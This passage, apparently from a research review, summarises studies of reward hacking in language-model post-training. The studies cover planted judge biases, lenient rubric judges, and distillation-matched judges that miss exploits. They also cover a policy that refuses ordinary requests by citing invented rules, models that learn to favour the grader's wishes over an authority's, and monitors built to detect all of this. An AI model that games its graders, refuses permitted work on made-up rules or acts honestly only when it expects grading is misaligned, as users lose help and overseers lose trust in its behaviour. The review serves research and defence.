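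Wang and colleagues tracked the gap between the total and clean rewards, and the shortcut's frequency among high-scoring responses. They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which both measures passed their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common step.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Onset (step) | Odds ratio in first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
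| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares how common the shortcut was in successful and unsuccessful responses before hacking began. Within each dataset, hacking began earlier in runs with a higher ratio. The researchers' explanation is that training for quality also reinforces features that tend to accompany it. Six runs are too few to rule out other causes, such as how common each feature was at the start.

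The layout spread most slowly after its onset, probably because it was hard to produce. Qwen3 4B produced it in 66% of trials when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. GRPO's division may partly explain the similar times, because bonuses of different sizes give the same advantages when the bonus is the only difference within a group.

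Hacking also made the policies worse at their tasks. Training with the clean reward raised the score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 with the clean reward and fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. On VerInstruct, however, Arena-Hard's judge gave the self-praising policy a higher score (10.5) than the policy trained on the clean reward (8.5).

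The researchers then tested whether AI monitors could find the onset using only the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores. Their own agent compared early and late responses, proposed a shortcut, measured its frequency and narrowed down the step at which it began. The best version of this agent was off by an average of 20 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by an average of 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model behind it. Monitors that read the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six cases. Each run had a single planted bias, and several overlapping biases would probably be harder to find.

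### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

Reward hacking can occur without a planted bias because judges already have biases of their own. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

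Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% without rising. On HealthBench, which neither judge had graded in training, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

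Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the response had only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point.

The rubrics had a separate problem that a stronger judge did not fix. When the panel judges used the medical rubrics, they preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted material,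 so longer responses with more claims scored higher. A bias against long answers could explain part of the preference for the original, but it less easily explains the drop in factual correctness.

The panel is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses became when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. Changes in the gap during training tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the same time as the panel's scores stopped improving, a plateau that the training judge's own scores did not show.

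Leniency seems to be an especially harmful error. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against seven flawed checkers on tasks where a program could compute the exact reward. In every repeated run, training with one overly lenient checker led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and training with another lowered it even more. A policy can repeat a response that wins undeserved credit, whereas undeserved rejections mostly withhold useful feedback.

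### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that writes out its reasoning is safer to train against. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold-standard judge and used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some judges output only a score, and others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges had also been distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then used each small judge to train policies for up to 1,200 GRPO steps and scored the results with the gold judge.

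The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge before policy training, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, for which 100 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the policies late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | High |
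| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on a fixed set of responses did not predict training outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking, but a much smaller judge with lower agreement did not appear to. Nearly all policies eventually earned close to the maximum reward from the judge that trained them. Larger score-only judges delayed the hacking, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented it.

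The high scores in the last two rows were also misleading. They rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000, then sharply. The researchers read more than 100 responses from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy in all of them. The policy refused ordinary requests, citing a rule it had invented, then added text endorsing the refusal. The gold judge kept giving high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this behaviour.

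The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 gave the policy a score of 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below o3 at 92.4%. The policy scored 39.1% on the hard-prompts section. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, using a related strategy that included made-up requirements favouring its own response.

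Distillation may explain why the gold judge missed the reward hacking. A small judge that imitates another judge's reasoning probably has the same weaknesses, so an exploit found against one works on the other. The score-only judges had different weaknesses, and the gold judge could detect responses that exploited them. If so, reward hacking still occurred with the reasoning judges, but the gold judge could not detect it. GPT-4.1's scores show that the weakness extends beyond judges that share training data, so a second judge isn't a reliable check unless people also read some of the responses.

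### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Reward bias substitution, the shift from a corrected bias to another one, depends on correlations between features.

A small example shows how. Suppose the length and expressed confidence of the starting policy's responses are normally distributed, each with variance 1, and have correlation $\rho$. The reward is $a$ times length plus $b$ times confidence. By the formula for the optimal policy, training changes the averages by

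$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = \frac{a + \rho b}{\lambda}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = \frac{\rho a + b}{\lambda}.$$

Hedging adds words, so longer responses tend to sound less confident. Let $\rho = -0.5$, with $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. Training then raises length by 0.75 and leaves confidence unchanged. If the developer removes the reward for length, so that $a = 0$, training lowers length by 0.25 but raises confidence by 0.5, because the reward for length no longer holds confidence down.

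An audit on a fixed set of responses would not reveal this. It would show that the score no longer depends on length and depends on confidence exactly as much as before. Whether the correction has a side effect depends on $\rho$ among the policy's own responses. If $\rho$ were 0, confidence would rise by 0.5 with or without the correction. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that, with the same reward model, correction and audit data, four different starting policies can lead to a clean success, a success with side effects, a substitution or an overcorrection. The audit can't distinguish these outcomes even if it includes the true quality of every response. An evaluator can distinguish them by comparing the responses of policies trained with and without the correction, if the evaluator measures true quality and the other features.

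The main experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and a Skywork V2 reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the drop on TriviaQA.

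The length penalty caused the decline, because training without it left accuracy and confidence at their original levels. It is less clear whether the penalty corrected a bias. Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model already penalized padding, so the length penalty may have made an existing bias worse.

Published corrections can also fail in ways that an audit can miss. Lamparth and colleagues adjusted the scores of five reward models for length. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between score and length, pooled over prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the correlation was negative in all four recent models after the adjustment, and in three of them it was stronger than before. None of 30 published works on correcting biases reported enough about the trained policy's other features to rule out substitution.

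### A reward model with an information bottleneck

An alternative to correcting biases one at a time is to limit how much the reward model can use. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do this with a model called InfoRM. Let $U$ be a preference pair with its prompt, $W$ the human preference, and $T$ a compressed representation from which the model calculates its scores. Training aims to maximize

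$$I(T;W) - \beta\, I(U;T\mid W).$$

The first term rewards keeping information that predicts the preference. The second penalizes keeping any other information, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. In practice, the network converts each response into a normal distribution and samples $T$ from it. The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry term plus a penalty for the distance between that distribution and a standard normal one, so storing details about a response increases the penalty.

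The bottleneck can remove only information that doesn't help to predict preferences, so length can survive it if raters usually preferred longer responses.

InfoRM's second use is detecting responses that look unlike anything the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the starting policy's representations, then measure a new response's Mahalanobis distance from them:

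$$D(t) = \sqrt{(t-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(t-\mu)}.$$

This measures distance relative to the usual spread. For example, a deviation of 3 counts as only 1 in a direction where responses have a standard deviation of 3. If the representations are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a cut-off that only 1% of ordinary responses should exceed. The researchers measure how severe the hacking is by the share of responses above this cut-off. They also subtract a multiple of $D$ from the reward during training.

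In tests with four language models, responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were much further from the starting distribution than other responses. On helpfulness prompts with Qwen2.5 7B, a policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty won 73.9% of comparisons against one trained with a standard reward model and lost 10.4%. Adding a KL penalty to the standard reward model made it more competitive. On harmlessness prompts, this combination won 37.8% of comparisons and lost 29.7% against InfoRM without the distance penalty, but won 27.1% and lost 33.9% against InfoRM with it.

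GPT-4 both labelled the hacked responses and decided the comparisons, so an exploit that fooled GPT-4 would count as a success in both the labels and the comparisons. The distance measures how unusual a response is rather than how bad it is, so a real improvement that looked very different from the starting policy's responses would incur the same penalty as a hack.

### Evidence from AI companies

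OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a surface feature that spread through released models. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward tended to favour responses mentioning goblins or gremlins over other responses to the same task.

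The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without the personality, even though this reward had never graded them. Some of the affected responses entered the training data for later models. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and showed the habit too.

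A policy can also learn about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded a certain coding style and that an authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. The other set reversed the two preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used the style shows whether the model follows the grader's preference over the authority's.

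This difference grew during reinforcement learning, while the difference in similar comparisons without a grader stayed near zero. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on the documents' description of what the grader rewards. In one test, the model had to choose between breaking a promise to its supervisor and admitting that it couldn't finish a task. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model could pass an honesty test because it expects the grader to reward honesty, and then behave differently where it expects no grading. This could happen even if the grader were perfect.
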